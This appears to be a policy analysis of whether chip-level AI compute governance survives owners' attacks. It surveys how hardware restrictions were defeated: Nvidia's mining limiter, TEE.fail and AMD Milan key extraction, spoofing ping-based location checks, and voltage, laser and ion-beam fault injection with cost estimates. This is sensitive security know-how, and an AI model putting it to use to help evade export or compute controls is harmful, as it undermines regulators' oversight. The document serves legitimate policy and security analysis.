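In May Nvidia began shipping a revised RTX 3060 that would not work with the leaked driver, and it extended the limiter to new units of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080. Cards already sold did not change. By August the mining program NBMiner could run the limited cards at about 70% of full speed. In February 2022, intruders who had stolen data from Nvidia demanded that it remove the limiter. In May 2022, less than 15 months after Nvidia announced the limiter, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on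 most of the limited models, and owners only had to download it. NBMiner did the same within days. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the restriction from its drivers the next month.

The first failure is easier to overlook in planning than the second. Manufacturers need internal tools that bypass their own restrictions for use in testing and repair, and if a tool with a valid signature leaks, the result is a class break. CERT/CC describes a related hazard in the UEFI Shell, a diagnostic program that many manufacturers include in their firmware. Its commands can inspect and change a computer's memory before the operating system starts, and many manufacturers rely on hiding the program when Secure Boot is on.

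A license check on an AI accelerator would not necessarily fail within 15 months, as the limiter did. The limiter had to detect one kind of calculation among all those a graphics card runs, and miners could look for ways to disguise their work. A license check only has to verify a signature, which is a much better understood problem. Nvidia was also protecting its relations with gamers, not national security, so it presumably spent less on the limiter than it would on a license check. On the other hand, the people who beat the limiter were software developers in a hobbyist market, with far less money than a large AI company or a state. The precedent is the strongest evidence against rules that require the chip to identify what its owner is computing, such as a limit that applies to AI training but not to other work.

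### Devices that held out

Some mass-market devices have long resisted their owners' attempts to break their security. The best example is probably Microsoft's Xbox One, released in November 2013. In a 2019 talk, Tony Chen, who worked on the console's security, explained that the designers had treated the owner as the attacker. They trusted nothing outside the main processor and encrypted memory as well as the disk. Microsoft later gave owners a developer mode in which they could run their own programs, which removed one of the usual motives for breaking a console's security.

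A software attack in 2024 reached only part of the Xbox One's system, and Microsoft patched it. The lowest layer held for more than 12 years, longer than most data centers would keep an accelerator. Then, in March 2026, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that precisely timed disturbances to the power supply could make the original model's boot ROM run unapproved code. Somebody has to open each console and attach equipment to it, so repeating the attack takes much more work than running a downloadable program.

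The iPhone record is also fairly good. MacRumors notes that checkm8 was the last publicly known boot ROM exploit of its kind before usbliter8. The A12 went on sale in September 2018, so it lasted almost eight years before usbliter8, and the A14, from 2020, has withstood the attack. Higher layers have done less well. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws, adapted an attack on the Pixel 9 phone to the Pixel 10 despite new hardware protections. An attacker who has broken one generation of a product can often reuse much of the work on the next.

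The Switch is a more modestly encouraging example, because correcting its boot ROM made new consoles more laborious to attack, though not unbreakable. After Nvidia and Nintendo made the correction, the USB method no longer worked on new consoles, and people who wanted to run their own software turned to modchips, small circuit boards that someone has to solder into each console.

These cases show that a device in its owner's hands can go unbroken for more than a year or two. They are weaker evidence that an accelerator would last a decade. The record includes only public breaks, and a company or state that broke its own accelerators to escape a rule would have no reason to disclose it. The reward is also larger for accelerators, since 100,000 of them at $30,000 each are worth $3 billion, while breaking a console saves its owner the price of some games. Finally, most of the years in which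 these devices went unbroken came before AI models could search code for flaws.

### Patching when the owner prefers the flaw

Ordinary patching assumes that a device's owner wants its flaws fixed. The vendor writes a fix, tells customers about it, and leaves them to install it. Even willing owners don't always do so. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reports that in July 2026 researchers found more than 36,000 server management controllers on the open internet with a 13-year-old flaw. Their owners had nothing to gain from the flaw, but had neglected it or didn't know about it.

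An owner who wants to escape a rule can benefit from a flaw, which changes each stage of the process, starting with discovery. Large customers often find and report flaws in the products they use because they want them fixed. The operators of the biggest AI data centers know their accelerators better than almost anyone outside the manufacturer, but under a restrictive rule some of them would have a reason to keep the flaws they found secret. The manufacturer and the regulator would then learn of a flaw late or not at all.

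Disclosure also works differently when the customer is the attacker. Vendors try to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, so that customers can install it before attackers know where to look. The EDK II disclosure was supposed to wait until January, but the firmware maker AMI published its fix early, and the fix revealed the flaw. Kershaw writes that AI tools have cut the time between the release of details and a working exploit to hours. A customer who wants protection can patch quickly, but if the customer is the attacker, the patch shows them the flaw however well the disclosure is managed.

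An owner can also decline a firmware update, or install it on only a few machines to appear compliant. Manufacturers have some leverage because they can tie updates to things the owner wants, as console makers do when they require current firmware for new games and online play. Nvidia could make new software features depend on new firmware, but a company satisfied with what its accelerators already do could go without those features for a year or two.

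A regulator could instead require rollback protection, which is meant to stop chips from running old firmware. This protection has to work on a machine whose owner is trying to defeat it, and it can have flaws. A record published by GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, describes an error in AMD's firmware for confidential computing that could let someone with privileged access return to an older version. Rollback protection also has no effect until the chip has accepted the new version at least once, so an owner can avoid it by never installing the update.

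An expiring license deals with that problem better, because the owner no longer benefits from doing nothing. If the regulator renews monthly licenses only for chips with current firmware, an owner who refuses an update has at most a month before the chips stop. However, the chip itself enforces the expiry date. If the flaw lets the owner skip the license check, the chips will keep running on the old firmware even without a license.

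A remote verifier is in a stronger position because the chip's owner cannot alter the verifier's software. It can refuse any report that shows outdated firmware, as AMD's customers can. This works only while the reports are truthful, and some firmware flaws would let an owner extract the key that signs them. An update cannot fix a flaw in the boot ROM, so the verifier would have to either reject every chip of that design, including those of owners who had followed the rules, or keep accepting reports it could no longer trust.

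## Stolen keys that let other machines pose as compliant chips

A remote verifier can check only a signature, and anyone who copies the chip's key can produce the same signature on a machine that enforces no rules, even an ordinary server without an accelerator. The extent of the damage depends on which secret the thief has copied.

### What one theft yields

Some secrets are identical in every chip of a design. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that AMD's EPYC Milan server processors all hold the same key in their boot ROM that decrypts firmware. Anyone who extracts such a key from one chip has it for the whole design, so a single theft can be enough for a class break.

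A root secret belongs to one chip, which uses it to derive its other keys. A thief who has the root secret can derive those keys too, including those the chip would use only after a future firmware update, so updating the chip doesn't lock the thief out. The H100's device key is a root secret in this sense, because the GPU combines it with hashes of the firmware to make its attestation key.

An ordinary device key signs one chip's reports, and no other key depends on it, so it is the least useful of these secrets to steal. It is even less useful if it is tied to one firmware version, because the verifier can stop accepting that version, and the updated chip will then sign with a key the thief doesn't have.

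If every chip has its own key, a thief who steals one key can't impersonate the other chips, but many machines can still use it to pose as the same chip. If a regulator accepts usage reports from any genuine accelerator, a company could copy one key to 10,000 machines with disabled meters and pass every check until the regulator noticed the duplicates.

If the regulator instead keeps a register and expects each chip to report under its own identity, a stolen key lets a machine pose only as the chip the key came from, so the company needs 10,000 keys. Whether the rule works then depends on the cost of extracting each additional key. That cost was low in two recent attacks on server processors.

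### TEE.fail

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a processor that can run a customer's program while preventing the machine's operating system from reading the program's data. Confidential computing relies on TEEs. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors. The researchers first made the attack public in October 2025.

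The attack uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker record the data passing through. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from secondhand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which an owner already has. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) relays a report that the attack takes three minutes.

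The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. This let the researchers recognize repeated values and work out the key by watching a single signing operation. An earlier version of Intel's technology, for consumer processors, did not have this weakness. Intel changed the encryption when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

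The stolen key was the one an Intel machine uses to certify its attestation keys, and it came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. Chuang and colleagues could use it to create their own attestation keys and sign false reports on any processor.

Chuang and colleagues were able to run AI software with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check, but they do not report extracting a key from a GPU. The extracted keys that the researchers say "can be used to compromise Nvidia's GPU Confidential Computing" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025) were Intel's. To pass the check, they took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. This presumably worked because the software that should have tied the GPU to the computer was running in an Intel environment whose reports they could now forge.

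An owner could use the same trick to pass off modified GPUs elsewhere as compliant, using attestations from one compliant GPU. But TEE.fail is not evidence that anyone can read an H100's device key, which is stored in fuses on the chip, not in memory that an interposer can monitor.

Chuang and colleagues also showed how software can bring back the problem of a shared secret. Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential programs, gives the same master key to every machine that validates its transactions. The researchers extracted a private key from one machine, used it to obtain the master key, and could then read confidential data across the network. Each processor had its own hardware key, but this did not confine the breach to one machine because they all shared the master key.

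Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. Neither plans to issue a mitigation, SC Media reports, and Intel has indicated that no microcode update could change the memory encryption. Their position is reasonable for products sold to cloud companies that guard their own buildings, but it does not help a regulator who is concerned that the company that owns the building might carry out the attack.

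### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

An attack by Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, extracts the root seed, the secret from which a Milan server's processor derives the keys that sign its attestation reports. The attack requires no special equipment, only administrator control of the server and the ability to replace its startup firmware, which an owner can do remotely.

AMD had designed these keys to limit the harm from firmware flaws. Its earlier processors signed every report with one fixed key, so an attacker could install old firmware, exploit a flaw to extract the key, and then claim to be running any version. Starting with Milan, AMD tied the signing key to the firmware version through a chain of hashes. In simplified form, the root seed is s₂₅₅, and hashing each value gives the one below it:

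sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware of version v receives a secret value, sᵥ, and derives its signing key from it. Hashing sᵥ gives the value for the previous version, and nobody can feasibly reverse the hash, so version 5 can compute the values for versions 4 and below but not for version 6. An attacker who takes over old firmware can therefore sign only as that version or an earlier one, and verifiers can refuse reports signed by old versions.

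This protection worked at first. In 2021 AMD disclosed a flaw in Milan's boot ROM. It couldn't change the boot ROM, so it raised the version number of the firmware that loads next. Shen and Qin turned the flaw into a working attack and found that the flaw alone gave them keys only for the oldest version. However, AMD had blocked only reads of the fuses that store the seed, and the researchers used write access to recover it. From s₂₅₅ they could compute the key for any version, including ones AMD has not yet released. A verifier that required current firmware would accept their forged reports.

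Every Milan processor has its own seed, but the same software can extract any of them. Shen and Qin published their code, so repeating the extraction takes mostly machine time. This is a class break, and revoking a few stolen keys would not end it, because the owner of any Milan server might have copied its seed.

In April 2026, AMD told the researchers that the seed extraction required no action, because an attacker must first exploit the flaw it had already disclosed. The attacker does need that flaw, but it is permanent on Milan, and AMD's remedy for it depended on the seed staying secret. In May, AMD issued a security brief on the boot ROM attack. Newer AMD processors have an additional check that blocks this attack.

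Neither TEE.fail nor the Milan attack targeted an AI accelerator. The Milan attack is the more worrying precedent because the H100 also relies on a boot ROM and a secret stored in fuses.

### How a ping limits distance

Location checks are the proposal most exposed to stolen keys. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), made an early case for basing these checks on signal delay. Transformer notes that GPS is a poor alternative because its signals don't reach through data center walls and are easy to fake.

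A landmark server, whose position the regulator knows, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature. The server checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip and measures how long the exchange took. The chip's distance d then has an upper limit:

d ≤ c × (T − t) / 2

Here T is the total time, t is the shortest time in which the chip could produce the signature, and c is the signal's speed. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, or about 200 km in optical fiber. Since the signal travels both ways, each millisecond of round trip allows at most 150 km of distance, or 100 km by fiber. A cautious regulator would use the 150 km figure, because an owner might send signals by radio for part of the route.

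If a chip registered in Singapore replies to a landmark there in 2 milliseconds, not counting the time it takes to sign the reply, it is at most 300 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. More landmarks narrow down the chip's possible location, because it must be within range of all of them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

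An owner can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. AI Frontiers points out that a long delay would leave a suspiciously large area of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people can evade delay-based geolocation. This is a serious problem for systems that estimate a position from the delays, because slowing the replies to some landmarks can shift the estimate. It is less serious for systems that use delays only to set upper limits on distance, because extra delay can only raise those limits.

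An owner who extracts the GPU's key can defeat the check even though this arithmetic still holds. The owner loads the key onto a cheap server in the Singapore data center and ships the GPU to Shenzhen. The server signs each challenge in time. The signature is valid and the 300 km limit is correct, but the limit applies to the server, not the GPU.

One server could pose as every chip in a shipment, but it would need each chip's key because the regulator expects a response from each one. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, says in AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and "very small and difficult to remove." A smuggler with 5,000 GPUs would need years to extract all the keys if each one took skilled laboratory work. But if someone found a software attack like the one on Milan, the smuggler could collect them all before shipping the GPUs.

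Smugglers already use a cruder method to pass off one machine as another. In 2025 testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen described an investigation by The Information. It found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines.

### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses whether location checks would be worthwhile. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four of their requirements, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

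CSET concludes that the government could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost." It compared pings with inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

The report also finds "significant shortcomings" that its authors think have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. Pings also don't reveal who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could rent a GPU in Malaysia without affecting the result. A well-resourced adversary could also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

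CSET concludes that pings would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs. It recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (the Commerce Department's export control agency) run a central system, and that inspectors follow up the leads. Companies could at first choose their own method.

Treating a ping as a lead is sensible, because a lead doesn't have to be right every time. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Many of the people involved are probably resellers who could copy a serial number but not extract a key from silicon, and pings should catch some of them. Pings would be least useful against a state or a large company that could extract keys, since its smuggled chips would produce no leads. Random inspections would still have some chance of finding the GPUs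 missing.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the US to use a system of this kind. The system is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring tool, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not given a start date. According to Voltgrid News, the tool's attestation feature works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the older H100 even though that chip supports attestation for confidential computing.

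### Revocation and duplicate identities

Verifiers normally respond to a stolen key by revoking that chip's key or by rejecting every report from the flawed firmware version. Rejecting a version works against a key tied to that version, but not against a root secret like Milan's seed, which can produce a valid key for whatever version the verifier requires. The verifier would then have to reject the chip itself, and perhaps every chip of that design if the extraction method works on all of them.

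Revocation also depends on somebody noticing the theft. A hospital whose key leaked would want to report it, but a chip owner who extracted a key to escape a rule would not. If a chip only sends reports and doesn't need a valid key to run, revoking its key won't stop it, so the regulator still has to send someone to look for the chip.

The most obvious sign of a copied key is one identity appearing in two places at once. If the same chip seems to answer landmarks in Singapore and Frankfurt at about the same time, each within 2 milliseconds, at least one of the replies comes from a machine using a copied key. Verifiers can spot this only if they pool their records, because a verifier that receives a single report from the copied identity would see nothing unusual. A central system like the one CSET recommends would make the comparison much easier.

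Looking for duplicate identities works well against a company that copies one key to 10,000 machines, but poorly against a smuggler. The smuggler needs only one machine to answer for each missing GPU and can keep the real GPU from answering. The regulator would then see each identity once, in the right place.

### Vouching for the data center

After TEE.fail, some services that rely on TEEs began checking whether a machine was in a trusted data center. Chuang and colleagues also suggest a stricter approach, in which users accept only listed processors that they know are in secure places.

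*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the processor's attestation report with a second report from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component on the server that the cloud provider certifies. The verifier checks that the two reports agree about how the machine started, so an attacker can't pair a report from a machine at home with credentials from a data center. The researchers built a version for Intel processors on Google Cloud. They assume that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers.

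*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method without the extra module. The organization that runs a data center signs a certificate for each processor's unique ID, and the verifier checks that the ID in the attestation report matches. A key stolen from another processor would fail this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the ID of the processor it came from. In tests the check added about 5 milliseconds. The organization can also revoke its own certificates immediately, without waiting for the manufacturer. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD can issue signing keys that identify a particular cloud provider.

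These methods protect a customer from an impostor outside the data center, but they don't protect a regulator from the organization that runs it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have physical access to the organization's machines. A company trying to escape a rule could therefore certify its own modified servers. The methods would be more useful if the data center's operator had no stake in breaking the rule, as when an AI company rents chips from an independent cloud provider, or if the regulator's inspectors compiled the list of processors themselves.

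### Fingerprints instead of keys

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a GPU by its physical quirks, so that there is no key on the chip to steal. The test makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units reach it, and that order is the chip's fingerprint.

A fixed fingerprint would be as easy to copy as a password. Tee and Happel therefore start each race from a seed, a number that changes which threads take part and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later a landmark server would send one of those seeds that it had not used before, time the reply, and compare the result with the record.

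Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 data center GPUs with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, accuracy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. This is promising for such a small test, but the interval is consistent with an error rate as high as 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 wrong identifications in every round of checks on 100,000 GPUs. Similar fingerprints would also be more common in a larger group. Tee and Happel expect that a larger system would need more measurements per chip, and they have not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable as GPUs age, travel and change temperature.

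Timing is a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, but a signal's round trip between Shenzhen and Singapore adds only about 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, or 26 by fiber. An owner who made the test run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the move. Tee and Happel recognize that overclocking the GPU or improving the code could speed up the test that much, and that the method fails if someone can simulate a GPU well enough to predict its answers. They suggest developing many different tests, so that an owner who had beaten the known ones could not be sure of passing the next.

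Fingerprinting also creates a new secret to protect, the manufacturer's database of seeds and expected answers. With eight recorded runs per seed, as in the study, weekly checks for five years would require about 100 minutes of measurement per GPU before sale. Anyone who stole the database could look up the answer to every future challenge and reply on behalf of any GPU in it.

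## Physical tampering that must be repeated on each chip

An owner who can't find a usable flaw in an accelerator's firmware, or copy its keys with software, can still attack the hardware. Most physical attacks require someone to open a server, attach equipment to a chip or put the chip under a microscope, and repeat the work on the next chip. Each chip takes anywhere from minutes, with a circuit board costing about $33, to days, with an instrument costing several hundred thousand dollars.

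Much of the public evidence on these costs comes from the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) that Raspberry Pi sells for about a dollar. An accelerator is far larger and has much finer circuitry, which should make it harder to attack. But Raspberry Pi designed the RP2350 to resist physical interference, whereas the threat model for confidential computing on the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. The RP2350 figures could therefore be too low or too high for an accelerator.

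### Kinds of physical attack

A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it is processing. In a side-channel attack, someone records these variations, perhaps millions of times, and uses statistics to work out a secret key. The recording doesn't damage the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that commercially available tools are good enough to attack small encryption circuits this way.

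Defenses against side-channel attacks can work well. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 for a practical attack on its hardened encryption code, which splits secret values into random pieces and shuffles the order of operations. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that nobody had won after almost six months. The company then switched off the shuffling to make the task easier and extended the deadline to October 31, 2026. However, $20,000 may be too little to attract the people most likely to succeed.

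In fault injection, the attacker disturbs a chip at a precise moment to cause a mistake, such as skipping an instruction. The most common physical attack on firmware protected by secure boot is a brief change in the supply voltage while the chip is checking the signature, according to *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part study of FlexHEG (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). The voltage change can make the chip accept unapproved firmware.

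Voltage attacks are cheap. *Matthias Kesenheimer's PicoGlitcher*, an article on Hackster, describes a tool that costs less than €30 to build. In *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico*, Kesenheimer reports that 2.5% of attempts on an RP2350 worked, so about 50 tries were enough to read its protected memory. A script runs the tries, and a failed one usually requires only a restart.

An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil affects a smaller area of the chip than a voltage change does. *SoK* (2025), a survey of fault injection, puts the minimum cost of one such attack, on a random number generator, at about $30,000.

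Lasers are more precise still, but the attacker must first expose the silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser based processor hacking* prices a top commercial laser system at up to $150,000 and a cheaper but still effective one at $10,000, and describes plans for a home-built version for about $500. Opening the package has become easier too. According to *Fraktal's Open Source Laser Fault Injection Rig Has a Surprise Second Use*, one low-cost system burns through a package in under a minute. Its developer claims a success rate close to 100%, though the user will probably have to sacrifice one chip to find the right settings.

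An attacker can also leave the main chip alone and replace or add parts on the circuit board around it. This takes ordinary electronics skills. The TEE.fail researchers built their device for reading memory traffic for less than $1,000. What such an attack can achieve depends on where the designers put the rule. Petrie and Aarne note that signals are much harder to modify if they stay inside the main chip. One place they consider for FlexHEG's checks is a management module that plugs into the server. One advantage they see is that a data center can easily swap the module for a FlexHEG version, but an owner could swap it back just as easily unless something else detected the change.

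Probing and imaging are more invasive. The attacker removes the package, and sometimes layers of the chip, to read signals or stored data directly. In *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) at the security company IOActive used a focused ion beam, which scans a sample with charged atoms, to read the RP2350's permanent memory. Stored ones looked brighter than zeros. They estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on test chips, then one to two days for each target. The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent one out for about $200 an hour, or $400 to $600 with an operator.

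The method destroys the chip, because the attacker has to strip away its wiring, and there is a small chance of damaging the chip before the data is read. It is therefore a poor way to free large numbers of chips from controls. A smuggler who read a GPU's key this way could use it to answer location checks meant for that GPU, but would no longer have a working GPU. The method is much more useful for stealing a secret that all the chips share, or a single key that a careless verifier will accept from thousands of machines. The H100 keeps its device key in fuses. Zonenberg and colleagues expect similar techniques to work on other chips that use the same kind of antifuse memory as the RP2350, though they had not tested any.

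At higher power, an ion beam can also cut wires inside a chip and deposit new ones. An attacker could in principle use it to disconnect a license check and leave the rest of the accelerator working. This requires a detailed map of the circuit and a very skilled operator, and one wrong cut can ruin the chip.

### The RP2350 hacking challenge

Raspberry Pi released the RP2350 chip in August 2024 and invited hackers to extract a 128-bit secret from its permanent memory. Secure boot was supposed to stop the chip from running unsigned code, and access locks protected the secret. The chip also had circuits to detect voltage disturbances and a coprocessor that added checks and random delays to the startup code. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to succeed within a month. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

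By then there were four valid entries, each using a different method. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* says the company paid the full $20,000 for each. The security firm Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper by people behind all five attacks, describes them together. Most of the equipment costs in the table come from *Security Highlight* (2025) by Keysight, which makes electronic test equipment.

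| Attacker | Method | Result | Equipment cost | Fixed in 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Voltage | Chip misread its security settings and allowed debugging | Well under $1,000 | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Voltage | Chip skipped an instruction and ran unsigned code | Relatively low | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser | Chip checked one program's signature and ran another | Under €1,000 | Yes |
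| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Chip failed to lock its memory | No figure | Yes |
| IOActive | Ion beam | Team read stored bits, but only as combined pairs | Several hundred thousand dollars, or $400–600 an hour | No |

All five attacks required physical access. Keysight takes this as a sign that the chip had no obvious software flaws, which is an achievement for a one-dollar product. But Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated how effective its voltage detectors were, how difficult it was to inject several faults reliably, and how much laser attacks cost. The company took physical attacks seriously and still misjudged how hard they were, so a regulator should be wary of a manufacturer's own estimate of that difficulty.

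In July 2025 the company released a revised chip, the A4. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that the revision corrects the boot ROM, adds defenses to it, and changes the circuitry around the permanent memory. The company also stopped making the original version and withdrew the remaining stock. But it had already sold more than half a million of its own boards with the RP2350, and no update can put the new boot ROM into an old chip.

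The A4 did not fix the weakness that IOActive had found in the memory, so Raspberry Pi advised customers to store each secret bit next to its opposite. IOActive could see only whether a pair of bits contained a one, and since every pair now does, they all look the same. Raspberry Pi also suggested spreading a secret over a larger block of data, so that an attacker who learns to read the bits separately would have to read much more.

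### How research becomes routine

Muench said the voltage attack took several months, with many dead ends. Much of the work was learning where the chip was weak and when to disturb it. Every chip of the same revision has the same boot code and circuit layout, so anyone who learns this can use it on all of them, but they must still open, wire up or position each chip.

A later attack on the A4 shows how unequal the two kinds of work can be. Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, used about $250,000 of equipment, including a camera that detects the faint light transistors give off when they switch, to look for the circuit that controls debugging access. Raspberry Pi stores the setting that disables debugging in eight copies to guard against faults, but a single register (a small working memory) can override all eight. Plin photographed the chip while switching different bits in that register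 and compared the images, in five sessions of about 11 hours each. This narrowed the search so much that the successful laser scan covered only 0.006% of the chip's logic.

Once Plin had calibrated the laser, restoring debugging access took as little as five seconds. Plin then recovered a test secret and concluded that no firmware change could fully prevent the attack.

Plin tested only one chip. The circuit should be in the same place on every A4, so another attacker probably wouldn't have to repeat the 55 hours of imaging. But the five seconds don't include opening the package (which damages it), mounting the chip or aligning the laser. The experiment also doesn't show how many chips in a large batch would survive.

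Console modchips, like those for the Nintendo Switch, show how to reduce the remaining labor. Once a researcher has worked out when to disturb a console's processor, a supplier can build the timing into a small circuit board. The installer then only needs to know where to solder it. Keysight says that modchips typically cost less than $100 and that the voltage attacks on the RP2350 would suit a modchip.

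If someone developed a $100 modchip for an accelerator, an owner of 100,000 accelerators could buy one for each at a total cost of $10 million. At half an hour per installation, 100 technicians could finish in about three months. This is slower than loading a program, but fast enough to defeat a rule meant to last for years, so for that owner the modchip would have practically the same effect as a class break.

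Ion beam work has not become routine to the same extent. IOActive estimates that experience cuts a job from one or two weeks to one or two days, but each chip still requires a skilled operator.

### Whether a state could tamper with thousands of chips

Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid costs or reporting would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licensing logic. Well-funded groups outside government could also carry out some physical attacks, such as voltage attacks on a license check. States could edit circuits with ion beams or reverse-engineer a whole chip, but Ansari considers editing or probing thousands of chips one by one "economically implausible" even for a state. Ansari thinks a state is more likely to plant a backdoor during manufacture, and therefore recommends chips designed to reveal tampering, backed by inspections like those for nuclear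 materials.

Petrie and Aarne are less confident. They suggest that a state openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of technical experts to the problem and set up "systematic processes" for disabling the mechanisms on many accelerators. They think states can probably defeat the best existing protective enclosures, but the cost per additional device is hard to estimate. Whether such an attack could scale would depend on its success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money needed for each chip.

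The two positions are closer when the owner is cheating in secret. Petrie and Aarne agree that security need not be perfect, and they expect random inspections and tamper-evident packaging to limit what a secret program could do. But evidence of tampering does little to deter a state that has openly abandoned the agreement. The cost of repeating the tampering on each chip then matters much more, and Ansari gives no figures for it.

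IOActive's figures allow a rough check. If editing an accelerator took as long as reading an RP2350's memory, one or two working days, renting an ion beam and an operator would cost between $3,200 and $9,600 per chip. This is at most a third of the price of a $30,000 accelerator, so the work could be worth the money. The harder problem would be getting through enough chips:

chips freed per year = (instruments × hours of use per year × success rate) / hours per chip

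Suppose a state has 50 instruments, runs each for 6,000 hours a year, and succeeds with 80% of the chips. At 8 to 16 hours per chip, it would unlock between 15,000 and 30,000 chips a year. Processing a fleet of 100,000 would take roughly three to five years, which is probably too long to be worthwhile. With 500 instruments, it would take three to six months. At $500,000 each, those instruments would cost $250 million, compared with $3 billion for the fleet. Losing 20,000 accelerators to failed attempts would do little to deter the state if none of them would run without a license anyway.

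Cost alone is therefore a weak reason to rule out a state program. A shortage of instruments and skilled operators is a stronger reason, since 500 instruments running around the clock might need 1,500 operators. The time per chip is very uncertain, because IOActive's figure is for reading a simple chip that did not have to survive. Editing a working accelerator could take ten times as long, and 500 instruments would then need about three to five years. The edits might also fail on most chips.

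Ansari's argument is weaker for voltage attacks, which Ansari expects to be selective rather than industrial. Modchips are an industrial product, and they require neither an ion beam nor an expert for each device. If an accelerator were vulnerable to a similar attack, removing its restrictions would be cheap even if its circuits were hard to edit.

The best evidence would come from a repeated trial on production accelerators. A laboratory would defeat the protections on one chip, then apply the same method to perhaps 30 more, recording how long each took, how much expert work it needed, and whether the chip still ran at full speed. The times for the last ten chips would be more informative than the time for the first. If the last ten still took days of expert work each and many stopped working, Ansari would probably be right about all but the largest state programs. If technicians could do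 each in an hour, Petrie and Aarne's worry would be justified.

Thirty accelerators would cost about $900,000, which is little compared with the value of the fleets at stake. Thirty successes out of 30 would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, but that would be precise enough to settle most of the disagreement for that design and method. Published research seldom includes such a series, because one success is enough for a paper. A state could spend far more than a public laboratory on automating the work, so the laboratory's time per chip would be more likely to overstate than understate the time a state would need.

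## Does one break defeat the rule? The argument and its premises

A skeptic can argue in five steps that class breaks defeat device-level governance:

1. The chips in a fleet are alike, so an attack that works on one works on all of them.
2. Someone with an incentive to escape the rule will find such an attack.
3. Repeating the attack on each further chip is cheap.
4. Regulators will not notice in time.
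5. Regulators cannot repair the fleet.

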